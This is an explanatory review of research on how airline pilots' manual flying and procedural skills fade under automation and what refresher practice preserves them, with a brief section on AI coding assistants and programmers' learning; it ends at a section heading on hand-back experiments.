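Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, surveyed airlines' heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. He presented the results in 2025 in a talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale, a publisher for the training industry, covered the survey in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which gives the sample as 22 airlines in one place and 23 in another. Two of its percentages, 17 and 30, match four and seven airlines out of 23, so 23 is probably the right number. If so, each airline accounts for more than four percentage points.

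Thirty per cent of respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly manually. All the European airlines said they did know, but Advani doubted some of these answers because the respondents had said safety departments did the monitoring. He thought it should perhaps be the training department's job. A safety department may notice a run of hard landings without knowing which skill is missing, so the trainers do not know what to correct.

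Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights but disagreed about making any of it compulsory. Only 17 per cent of the airlines confined manual training to the simulator, but according to Halldale, survey comments described many airlines as discouraging or prohibiting practice with passengers aboard. Both can be true if "many" refers to the whole industry, or if managers count a few hand-flown landings as training. Halldale does not give the number of airlines that prohibit such practice.

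Managers also raised the concern about monitoring in their comments, saying that pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear a deviation will show up in the data. They said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they have more to learn. If this is common, an airline's average number of manual minutes would not show how little practice the pilots who most need it are getting.

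Advani announced a completely anonymous survey for 2026, which might produce franker answers. As of early December 2026, IDT does not appear to have published any results.

### Reported practice and actual skill

A small group of volunteers can show that something happens, such as a ban on raw-data approaches, but not how often it happens across the industry. Managers may describe the policy they intended rather than what happens, and pilots may misjudge how much they practise and how good they are. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1998 Australian report in which 43 per cent of pilots said their manual skills had declined after they moved to more automated aircraft. Nobody had tested the pilots before and after the move, so this figure measures what they believed about their skills.

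A study the foundation published in 2010 compared pilots' beliefs with their performance. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, 80 per cent of its 30 experienced US airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their combined scores when flying on basic instruments alone fell below the FAA's standard. The pilots may have overstated how much they practised, and they may have practised mostly with the flight director on.

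An airline could use recorded data to test the first explanation, and could begin to test the second if it also recorded when the flight director was off. But even an accurate count of minutes would not measure whether the practice works.

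## Experiments on how skills fade and what refreshes them

Researchers have to control how much practice people get to find out whether it works. In a retention experiment, they train people on a task, keep them away from it for weeks or months and then test them again. The drop in score since the end of training measures how far the skill has decayed. To test a refresher, researchers give it to some people partway through the gap and compare their final scores with those of people who had none.

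For takeovers, the score on the first attempt matters most. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review that Boeing prepared for NASA, report that the loss of skill after a break is greatest on the first try. According to Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review published by MITRE, they concluded that people typically regain their old level in fewer than half the trials they originally needed. An average over several attempts would therefore overstate how well prepared an operator is when they get only one.

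### Control and procedures after months away

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer used this design in an experiment they reported in 1960 and again in 1971. They taught two groups instrument flying in a Link Trainer, an early flight simulator, giving one group five training trials and the other ten. Control skills outlasted memory for procedures, and emergency procedures were among those that declined most. The group with ten trials did better throughout.

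Sitterley and Berge found a similar pattern in 1972 when they had people fly a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit. In Gawron's account, control skills declined only moderately until three months without practice, and the loss seemed to peak at about four months. Performance of procedures was already badly degraded after one month and much worse after four. If airline pilots lost skill at the same rate, a rule requiring three landings every 90 days would refresh their control skills in time, but their skill at procedures they had not used would have been fading for two months.

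Regulators used the 1971 research as guidance when they set recency rules, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Those rules let pilots fly under visual flight rules after almost two years without flying, as long as they carried no passengers. Flying on instruments, which is harder mentally, required more recent practice.

It is less clear why procedures fade faster. Gardlin and Sitterley think control and procedures differ mainly in how they are organised, and reject the idea that they are two different kinds of task. A moving pointer or horizon keeps showing the operator what to correct next, whereas many early experimenters asked people to memorise switch settings in an arbitrary order. A procedure whose steps follow logically from one another should be remembered for longer. In a 1978 experiment that Gawron describes, Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with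 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days.

### How much skill people lose

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 178 results from earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies. They expressed skill loss as a standardised difference, d:

d = (average score at the later test − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

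At d = −1, the average person has dropped to a level that about 84 per cent of people exceeded when training ended.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints these figures and repeats the analysis with studies from the same period. He included only studies in which people physically carried out a task, not those in which they only recited or recognised the steps. His "procedural skills" include both steering a vehicle and working through a sequence of switches, so his figures do not separate the two abilities that Mengelkoch and colleagues compared.

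| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: d (number of results) | Tatel's repeat, accuracy scores only: d (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
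| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

(Arthur and colleagues had three further results for gaps of less than a day, which showed no loss.)

The losses do not grow steadily from row to row. In the 1998 figures, people lost more in a fortnight than in one to three months, which would make no sense for a single task. Each row pools different tasks, so comparing rows mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task. The large first-week loss almost disappears in Tatel's repeat. Both analyses put the loss after six months at one standard deviation or more, but they have few results for gaps that long. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, gives a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time.

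The published version of Tatel's work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that skill declines by 0.08 standard deviations a month when measured by accuracy, and by 0.06 when measured by speed or a mix of the two. People who stopped practising lost half their training gains in about six and a half months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

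These are the best general estimates of how fast skills fade, but an airline could not use them to set a practice interval. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the real variation between accuracy results and 5 per cent of that between speed results. Accuracy also declined 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world ones, so laboratory experiments may overstate the loss at work.

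### Which refresher preserves which skill

Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum have run the most direct tests of refreshers, using a simulated waste-water plant. Starting up such a plant is a good example of a skill that automation leaves unused, because operators seldom need to do it. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught the start-up to 240 engineering students who had never done it before, in three experiments of 80 people each. The students trained for two hours, and the researchers excluded 14 who could not reach a minimum output.

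A week later, the students in each experiment had one of the following:

- practice, in which they started the plant four times and could consult the manual
- a skill test, in which they started it once, alone with the experimenter, after being told that a town's water supply depended on them
- symbolic rehearsal, in which they did computer exercises such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant
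- no refresher

Each refresher took about half an hour. After another week, everyone had to start the plant without help, and the researchers scored the first attempt.

The experiments differed only in the start-up procedure. In one, students followed 13 steps in a fixed order. In another, the final steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, students carried out a short second sequence alongside the main one. The table gives the average number of mistakes as a percentage of the maximum possible.

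| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

When Frank and Kluge pooled the experiments, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than a skill test. But the practice groups started the plant four times and students who took the test started it only once, so the advantage may come from the amount of practice rather than the kind.

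Some of this knowledge did little to help students start up the plant. When the steps depended on a reading, students who had rehearsed symbolically, by doing exercises about the start-up, produced less than one litre of gas on average. The average was 106 litres after practice, 160 after a skill test and 19 with no refresher. All four groups had averaged at least 350 litres at the end of training.

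In each experiment, even the best group's output had fallen by about a third or more only two weeks after learning the task. The scoring exaggerates this loss because Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts at the end of training with a single attempt at the final test. But they scored every group this way, so the comparison between refreshers still holds.

In the fixed-order experiment, practice also helped students monitor a tank, whose level they were supposed to check every 50 seconds during the start-up. Those who had practised made an average of 1.2 of the three checks, and those with no refresher made 0.3. People who remember a procedure well may have more attention left for monitoring. When students had two sequences to run at once, however, the refresher groups as a whole did no better at the checks than the group with no refresher.

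The same two psychologists had already compared refreshers in 2014, in two experiments with 68 people each. Practising the start-up and demonstrating it to an examiner both preserved people's ability to carry it out, though the demonstration took more mental effort. Symbolic rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge preserved what people knew about the start-up, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. An airline that uses an online quiz to refresh its pilots' emergency procedures should therefore expect the quiz to preserve their knowledge of the procedures better than their ability to carry them out.

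Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher, because it takes less time. Their results favor practice for work in which mistakes are dangerous. Employers can also use a test to find out who needs more training.

### Practising by hand, by tablet or by both

Automation can also take over mental work, such as calculating how much fuel a flight needs. Volz tested what happens to this skill in an experiment reported in *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018) and, with Dorneich, in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020). She taught 59 university students to work out headings, speeds, times and fuel on an E6-B, a hand-operated flight computer. They had to complete a practice test without errors before starting. They then solved six problems every two weeks for nine weeks, and 46 of them finished.

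One group used the hand-operated device in every session. Another, the automation group, used it in the first session, an automated version on a tablet in the next three, and the device again in the last.

| Group | Correct by hand, first session | Correct by hand, last session | Minutes taken, last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% | 8.9 |
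| Automation | 78% | 37% | 10 |

The automation group's score fell by about 40 percentage points, significantly more than the 20-point fall in the group that always worked by hand. It also reported more than twice the workload in the last session. Volz concludes that using the automated aid did not maintain the manual skill. Her evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the groups' scores in the last session did not differ significantly. The alternating group's decline did not differ significantly from that of either other group, so the experiment does not show whether practising half the time is enough.

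While using the tablet, the automation group got at least 95 per cent of the answers right. An employer who saw only those results would not have known that the students could no longer do the calculations by hand.

The average score of the group that always worked by hand dropped from 73 to 53 per cent by the second session and never recovered, despite practice every two weeks. But the students got faster, from 12 minutes in the second session to less than seven in the last. Volz had deliberately given them no feedback, and she thinks this may explain the drop. Without it, they seem to have learned to make the same mistakes faster. This is a reason to doubt rules that require a number of repetitions but no assessment of them, although a pilot gets more feedback from a bad landing than a student does from a wrong fuel calculation.

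### Initial mastery, spacing and similarity

People retain a skill longer if they initially train beyond the required standard, which researchers call overlearning. In a 1971 experiment with 80 students on a balancing platform, Melnick found that those who did 200 per cent extra practice remembered the task better after four weeks than those who did no extra practice. According to Gawron's review, Youngling and colleagues found that people who trained for 120 trials on simulated space missions lost half as much skill as those who trained for 60.

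Thorough training can make refreshers unnecessary for a while. Naylor and colleagues found in 1963 that rehearsing a whole task helped people who had trained for up to five days, but that no kind of rehearsal made a difference after ten days of training. On a tracking task, however, Ammons and colleagues found that the difference between people trained for one hour and people trained for eight had disappeared after two years. A well-trained operator can probably wait longer for the first refresher, but will still need one at some point in their career.

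Gardlin and Sitterley report conflicting results from comparisons between training packed into a short time and the same training spread out. They conclude that, if spacing matters at all, it matters much less than the amount of training or the complexity of the task.

In a 1969 Army experiment that Gawron describes, Grimsley tested some trainees on a missile control panel after four weeks and again two weeks later. They remembered more than trainees who waited six weeks for their first test. Macek and colleagues found that weekly rehearsal over six weeks was more effective than a warm-up after two weeks. But the people with more frequent sessions probably got more practice in total, so neither result shows that frequent short refreshers work better than occasional long ones.

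Gardlin and Sitterley found that practice helps more when it resembles the test. However, the equipment does not always have to be realistic. Grimsley taught a missile procedure to 60 Army trainees in three groups, one using a working panel, one a panel without electric power and one a reproduction. The steps were the same on every panel, and all three groups retained the procedure equally well. This supports Bainbridge's view that a primitive simulator can teach basic behaviour.

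She thought that fast, accurate control needed a more faithful simulator, but the evidence is mixed. Sitterley found in 1974 that people who had rehearsed a spacecraft landing without a moving display landed without crashing after four months, with no significant loss of skill. Close resemblance to one scenario may not be an advantage in training for unforeseen failures. Gardlin and Sitterley report that specific training works best for a specific task, but more general training is better when people train for longer and the task involves uncertainty.

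### Skills that people never learned

Refresher training can only restore a skill that the operator once learned. Bainbridge worried that operators would come to automated plants without ever having run one by hand, and AI tools now raise the same problem for programmers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to learn Trio, a software library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Engineer's Codex, a software engineering blog, the 52 participants were professional developers who had never used it. Half had an AI assistant and half had only documentation and web search. All solved two programming problems, then took a quiz on the concepts involved.

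The group with the AI assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, though a chart of the same results puts the second figure at about 65. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code does not work, which is the skill a programmer most needs when an AI tool has written something faulty. On average, the AI group did not finish significantly sooner. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that those who asked for explanations avoided much of the harm to their learning.

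Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the task, so they measured learning rather than skill decay. They did not test whether experienced programmers forget how to debug after years of using AI.

Later work broadly agrees, with exceptions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision, improved productivity but harmed understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI help improved people's performance at the time but left their later unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how they used it. By contrast, *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not harm learning.

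If an employer tests people only once, after years of automated work, those who fail may have lost the skill or never had it. The speed of retraining can help distinguish the two, since people who once mastered a task usually relearn it in less than half the original number of trials. Someone who needs the full course probably never learned the task, and a few hours of recurrent practice a year would not be enough to teach them. Employers could establish who has the skill to begin with by testing new staff without automation at the end of their initial training.

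### From student volunteers to working operators

Most of these experiments used students or recruits, who learned one fairly simple task in hours or days. Airline pilots have years of experience and might forget more slowly. In 1973 Wilson had 15 naval aviators land on a simulated aircraft carrier. According to Gawron's summary, those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those currently flying, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. With so few aviators, Wilson could easily have missed a real difference.

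The gaps between training and testing are also short. Of the 493 intervals in Tatel's dissertation, 44 per cent were shorter than a week and only 14 intervals were longer than a year. Using a monthly rate of loss from these experiments to predict loss over a 20-year career would be little better than guessing.

In these experiments, researchers usually stop people from practising altogether, whereas working operators keep using some of their skills. Airline pilots land by hand every week but almost never handle a stall at cruising altitude, so the results apply better to stalls than to landings. Occasional use seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap. He found no clear benefit for speed, and the studies he compared also differed in other ways.

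A small amount of practice may not be enough to maintain skills. In 1967 Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who had regular flying duties with pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency. Gawron reports that the proficiency-only pilots had more deficiencies, in everything from take-off to landing, and that those who had flown this way for two years or more had more deficiencies than those who had done so for less time. The most deficiencies occurred in tasks that required pilots to take in a lot of information while controlling the aircraft, as they must when an autopilot disconnects.

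## Simulator tests of working airline pilots

Unlike the volunteers in most retention experiments, airline pilots keep flying, but automation does most of the flying for them. To see how this affects their skills, researchers have tested working pilots in simulators with the automation switched off and compared their performance with how much practice they had been getting. Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft, though those with less recent practice flew less precisely. Many had serious trouble navigating without a computer and dealing with faulty instruments.

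### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested the widest range of skills. Their 16 volunteer pilots, seven captains and nine first officers (copilots) from US airlines, averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying with a copilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots flew an arrival, the descent towards an airport, at three levels of automation. At the two levels without the autopilot, they also flew an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter on a real flight: deviations of more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or a course needle at the end of its scale.

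| Assignments missed during the arrival | Autopilot on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences between the three levels were not statistically significant. On the approach, pilots strayed only three times from the radio beams that lead to the runway, and each time they noticed quickly and climbed away. They had more trouble with the missed approach, which happens fast. In the worse of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

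Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand control was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised raw-data flying to stay sharp. That conclusion is slightly generous, because although the pilots rarely missed an altitude, when they missed one while flying by hand they were off by more than 700 feet on average.

The navigation test went much worse. Pilots had to do without the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. They used radio beacons on the ground instead, which a pilot has to select one after another as the flight progresses. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, and none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. The errors came when they had to work out where they were and what to do next:

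- Four pilots never started a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach.

Only one pilot completed the eight navigation tasks without an error.

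Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and gave the pilots three such failures. The altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator was skewed, and a blockage made every airspeed reading false. In the first two failures, other cockpit instruments still read correctly.

| Pilots (of 16) who | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading | False airspeed |
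|---|---|---|---|
| remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the failures easily, but they found it harder to act on them in time. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of those who checked. When the airspeed reading was false, pilots often diagnosed the problem too late to prevent the stall warning, or diagnosed it correctly but did not make the right control inputs. When the warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which helps to prevent a stall, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem within two warnings, and the others had between four and 13.

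Seven pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included recognising puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. But the comparison is too small to show that practice is useless. Even if practice doubled a pilot's chance of diagnosing the heading fault, from 40 to 80 per cent, a comparison of seven pilots with nine would miss the effect more often than not. In the airspeed failure, almost everyone set off the stall warning, so there was little room for the groups to differ.

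### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Pilots are supposed to follow and check the navigation computer's work, which should keep them in mental practice. To see whether they do, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With all the automation on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time. This fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 7 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data.

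Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so wandering thoughts accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in these errors. These pilots also had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.76. Wandering thoughts had no significant link with errors in hand control.

The correlations fit Casner and colleagues' suggestion that pilots who stop following the automation lose the ability to do its work, but they also fit other explanations. Some pilots may be less attentive in general and would make more errors even if they had lost no skill. The correlations are also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. The true value of the 0.56 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to get some pilots to monitor more actively for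 months and then compare their skills with those of other pilots. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can monitor a reliable machine much better than they do now.

A related experiment makes the pilots look less careless. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York, choosing between two levels of automation as they would on a normal flight. The higher level did not increase wandering thoughts, which made up 18 per cent of answers, against 21 per cent at the lower level. Pilots also thought ahead about the flight more often at the higher level (56 per cent of answers against 29), as the designers of cockpit automation had hoped.

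Whether the flight was going well mattered more. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time when they were on track to meet their altitude and speed limits, and 7 per cent when they were about to miss one. The figure was 25 per cent when nobody was adjusting the automation and 2 per cent when one of the pilots was. Pilots seem to have let their minds wander when the flight needed less of their attention.

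However, an unannounced failure can happen at such a moment. Casner and Schooler also expect pilots' minds to wander more on a long, quiet flight than on a short, busy arrival with an experimenter watching. UC Santa Barbara describes another of their studies, in which pilots admitted to having unrelated thoughts up to half the time when nothing interrupted their monitoring, and often missed events as a result. Giving pilots something to do therefore seems to hold their attention while they are doing it. None of these studies tested whether it preserves their ability to diagnose a fault months later.

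### Rehearsed emergencies without the usual cues

Airline pilots practise many emergencies in the simulator, but they usually know what is coming. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether this training carries over to unexpected emergencies. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched those in their training. The pilots responded well and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly.

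This result casts doubt on the annual check as a measure of how well pilots can take over from automation. Passing shows that a pilot can carry out a known exercise on cue, but in a real takeover the pilot must also recognise which procedure applies. The result supports the FAA's recommendation that airlines add scenarios that pilots do not expect. The standard training may still help, because the experiment had no comparison group of pilots without it, who might have done even worse.

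### Recent hand-flying and steady airspeed

Casner and colleagues compared pilots who said they practised with pilots who said they did not. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) measured practice more finely, by the number of approaches each pilot had flown mostly by hand in the past month. He and three colleagues published the results in *Ergonomics* in 2010.

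His 66 volunteers flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline. In the simulator, they had to fly an approach on raw data with one engine shut down, in cloud and a crosswind. They followed the two radio beams of the instrument landing system. The localiser shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the glide slope shows whether it is too high or too low. The pilots were still in cloud at the height where they had to see the runway or abandon the landing, so they had to climb away on one engine.

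An examiner rated 78 per cent of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard. He or she rated the other 22 per cent as tolerable, meaning that they did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but should not serve as an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and put only one in a different category. All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator, so a pass covers a wide range of ability. The pilots may also have flown better than usual because they had just practised.

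The pilots had flown between zero and ten manual approaches in the past month, with an average of three. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Recent practice was not significantly correlated with how closely pilots followed the two beams. Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure.

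Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying matters more than hand-flying earlier in a career, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. He took more than 70 measurements of each pilot's flying, so chance alone would produce three or four significant correlations. He reported 12 for recent practice and six for career experience of less automated aircraft. The published figures imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice, under which weaker correlations count as significant, and a two-sided test for career experience. With a two-sided test for both, only five of the 12 correlations for recent practice would remain significant.

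The link with airspeed, one of the five, is the main evidence for the argument. Career experience was related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew. Airspeed also matters for safety, since Ebbatson found poor speed control in many accidents and incidents that investigators attributed to weak handling. But practice may not have caused the difference, because the pilots had some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who were good at it may have chosen to do it more often.

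### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Long-haul pilots fly fewer, longer flights than short-haul pilots, so they get far fewer landings regardless of whether they like hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used this difference to study the effect of practice. The researchers tested 126 pilots from one European airline on a raw-data approach in gusty wind and low cloud. The airline's rostering department chose the pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer.

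| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor, including total flying hours and time since flight school. Age probably doesn't explain this, because the long-haul first officers were on average younger than the short-haul captains.

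*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports the difference in dots, the marks on the display that show how far the aircraft is from the beam. The study divided the pilots in each fleet into those who kept correcting small errors and those who tolerated a steady one. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the short-haul groups' typical errors were 0.12 to 0.15 dots on the localiser and 0.17 to 0.18 on the glide slope. The long-haul groups' errors were roughly twice as large, at 0.24 to 0.28 and 0.31 to 0.41. The limit in a licence test is one dot, so a typical long-haul pilot was still well inside it.

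Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, who were probably among the 126. They ran the test at night, and the autopilot failed after the pilots had abandoned one approach. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the one-dot limit at some point. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

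The evidence on average accuracy is stronger. The correlation between group and error was 0.73 for the localiser and 0.74 for the glide slope, and an effect size above 0.5 usually counts as large. But the researchers deliberately chose the two groups likely to differ most, so the effect of practice among airline pilots in general is probably smaller.

The two fleets differ in more than practice. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the A340, which is more than four times as heavy and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar accept that pilots cannot fly them by hand identically. Training also differed in the 57-pilot comparison. The first officers' last two simulator sessions had reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had focused more on decisions.

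All the pilots in Ebbatson's study flew the same type of aircraft, and recent practice still predicted steadier airspeed. His pilots were volunteers who partly chose how much to practise, but the Airbus studies make up for that weakness. Together they make it likely that recent practice improves precision, although neither could prove it alone.

The tests also suggest that recency rules set a low standard. The long-haul first officers averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90 days, more than twice the three that US airline rules require. Pilots in their fleet still made errors about twice as large as those of the short-haul pilots.

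### Large errors and fine precision

Casner and colleagues found hand control mostly intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann wrote that manual skills erode. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the measures they used. A long-haul pilot a third of a dot off the glide slope would have counted as imprecise in the Airbus study but would have made no error in the 747 study, which counted an error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Pilots can lose a good deal of precision before they make mistakes that matter in service. Even Casner and colleagues found some weaknesses in hand control, which they described as "rustiness".

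The choice of measure does not fully explain why the studies' results differ. Seven long-haul captains failed by the standard of a licence test, which is an operational limit. The 30 airline pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* also fell below the US certification standard on all five basic manoeuvres they flew. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who often flew by hand. They could show that large errors were uncommon, but not that the pilots were as good as they had once been.

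A large jet responds slowly, so its path may look smooth even when the pilot is working hard. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, in *Combining control input with flight path data to evaluate pilot performance*, warn that measures of flight-path precision alone may be insensitive in such aircraft. In Ebbatson's thesis, trainees learning to fly a large jet followed the two beams no more accurately late in their course than early on, but the power of their control inputs, which depends mainly on the size of the movements, fell by 60 to 80 per cent in pitch and roll. Early in the course, they had stayed on the path with larger, coarser movements. A rusty airline pilot might also stay on the path this way, with less attention to spare for finding out what has failed.

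The studies of precision cannot show how well pilots would diagnose a failure. Ebbatson's pilots knew beforehand that the automation was unavailable, and the Airbus pilots had lost their autopilot and flight director but had no false readings to interpret. The 747 experiment did test diagnosis, and its pilots had far more serious problems than small deviations from the glide slope.

### Why the tests cannot say how much practice is enough

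None of these researchers varied how much the pilots practised. To measure the effect of practice directly, they would need to randomly assign pilots who fly the same aircraft to different amounts of raw-data flying for several months, then test them all with unexpected failures. An airline cannot use Ebbatson's correlation to predict what would happen if it asked every pilot for two more manual approaches a month, because the pilots who now fly the most by hand may differ from the rest in ability, enthusiasm or the routes they fly.

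The researchers also tested each pilot's skills at only one time, so they could not measure how fast anyone's skill was fading. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, nevertheless uses the 747 study to calculate how often pilots should train. He assumes that skill declines exponentially:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(0) is the pilot's initial skill, R(t) is the skill remaining after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He wants pilots to retrain before they fall below 80 per cent of their initial skill, a level they reach after ln(1/0.8) ÷ λ months.

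The training interval depends on λ, the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30 per cent in four months without practice, but they did not measure any such decline. He then uses a loss of 50 per cent in four months for his calculation, which gives a λ of 0.17 a month and an interval of 1.3 months. With the 30 per cent loss, λ would be 0.09 and the interval 2.5 months. Elsewhere in the article, he lists an interval of 2.5 to 3 months for the faster rate of forgetting, about twice what his own formula gives.

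Leonidov recommends basic manual training in the simulator every three months, which is more frequent than the annual checks he describes as standard. This may be a sensible policy, but his calculation is not evidence that training every three months is often enough.

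## Experiments with scheduled returns to manual control

Hand-back periods, in which operators briefly do an automated task by hand, should in theory keep them attentive. Psychologists tested the idea in the early 1990s with simplified flying tasks on desktop computers. They found that ten minutes of manual work raised the share of automation failures people noticed from about a third to more than 60 per cent. Later experiments with the same tasks have not clearly reproduced the gain. Handing control back also carries a risk, because people in driving simulators steered unsteadily for more than half a minute afterwards.

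### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Most of these experiments use NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that gives one person several flight-like tasks at the same time. Participants in the hand-back studies have three of them on the screen:

- In tracking, they use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- In fuel management, they switch pumps on and off to keep two draining tanks at a set level. Now and then a pump stops working.
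- In engine monitoring, they watch four gauges whose pointers wander around the middle of the scale. When a pointer shifts away from the middle, the engine has a malfunction, and they press the key for that gauge.

The computer can do any of the three tasks, but researchers interested in vigilance usually automate the monitoring. In the setup that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a red warning light comes on when the automation detects a malfunction, and the computer corrects the fault in four seconds. The researchers also program the automation to miss some malfunctions. When it does, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press the key. The main score is the percentage of these missed malfunctions that the participant catches.

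Each ten-minute block contains 16 malfunctions. Automation that is 87.5 per cent reliable corrects 14 and leaves two to the participant, while automation that is 56.25 per cent reliable leaves seven, or about one every minute and a half.

### How many failures people missed

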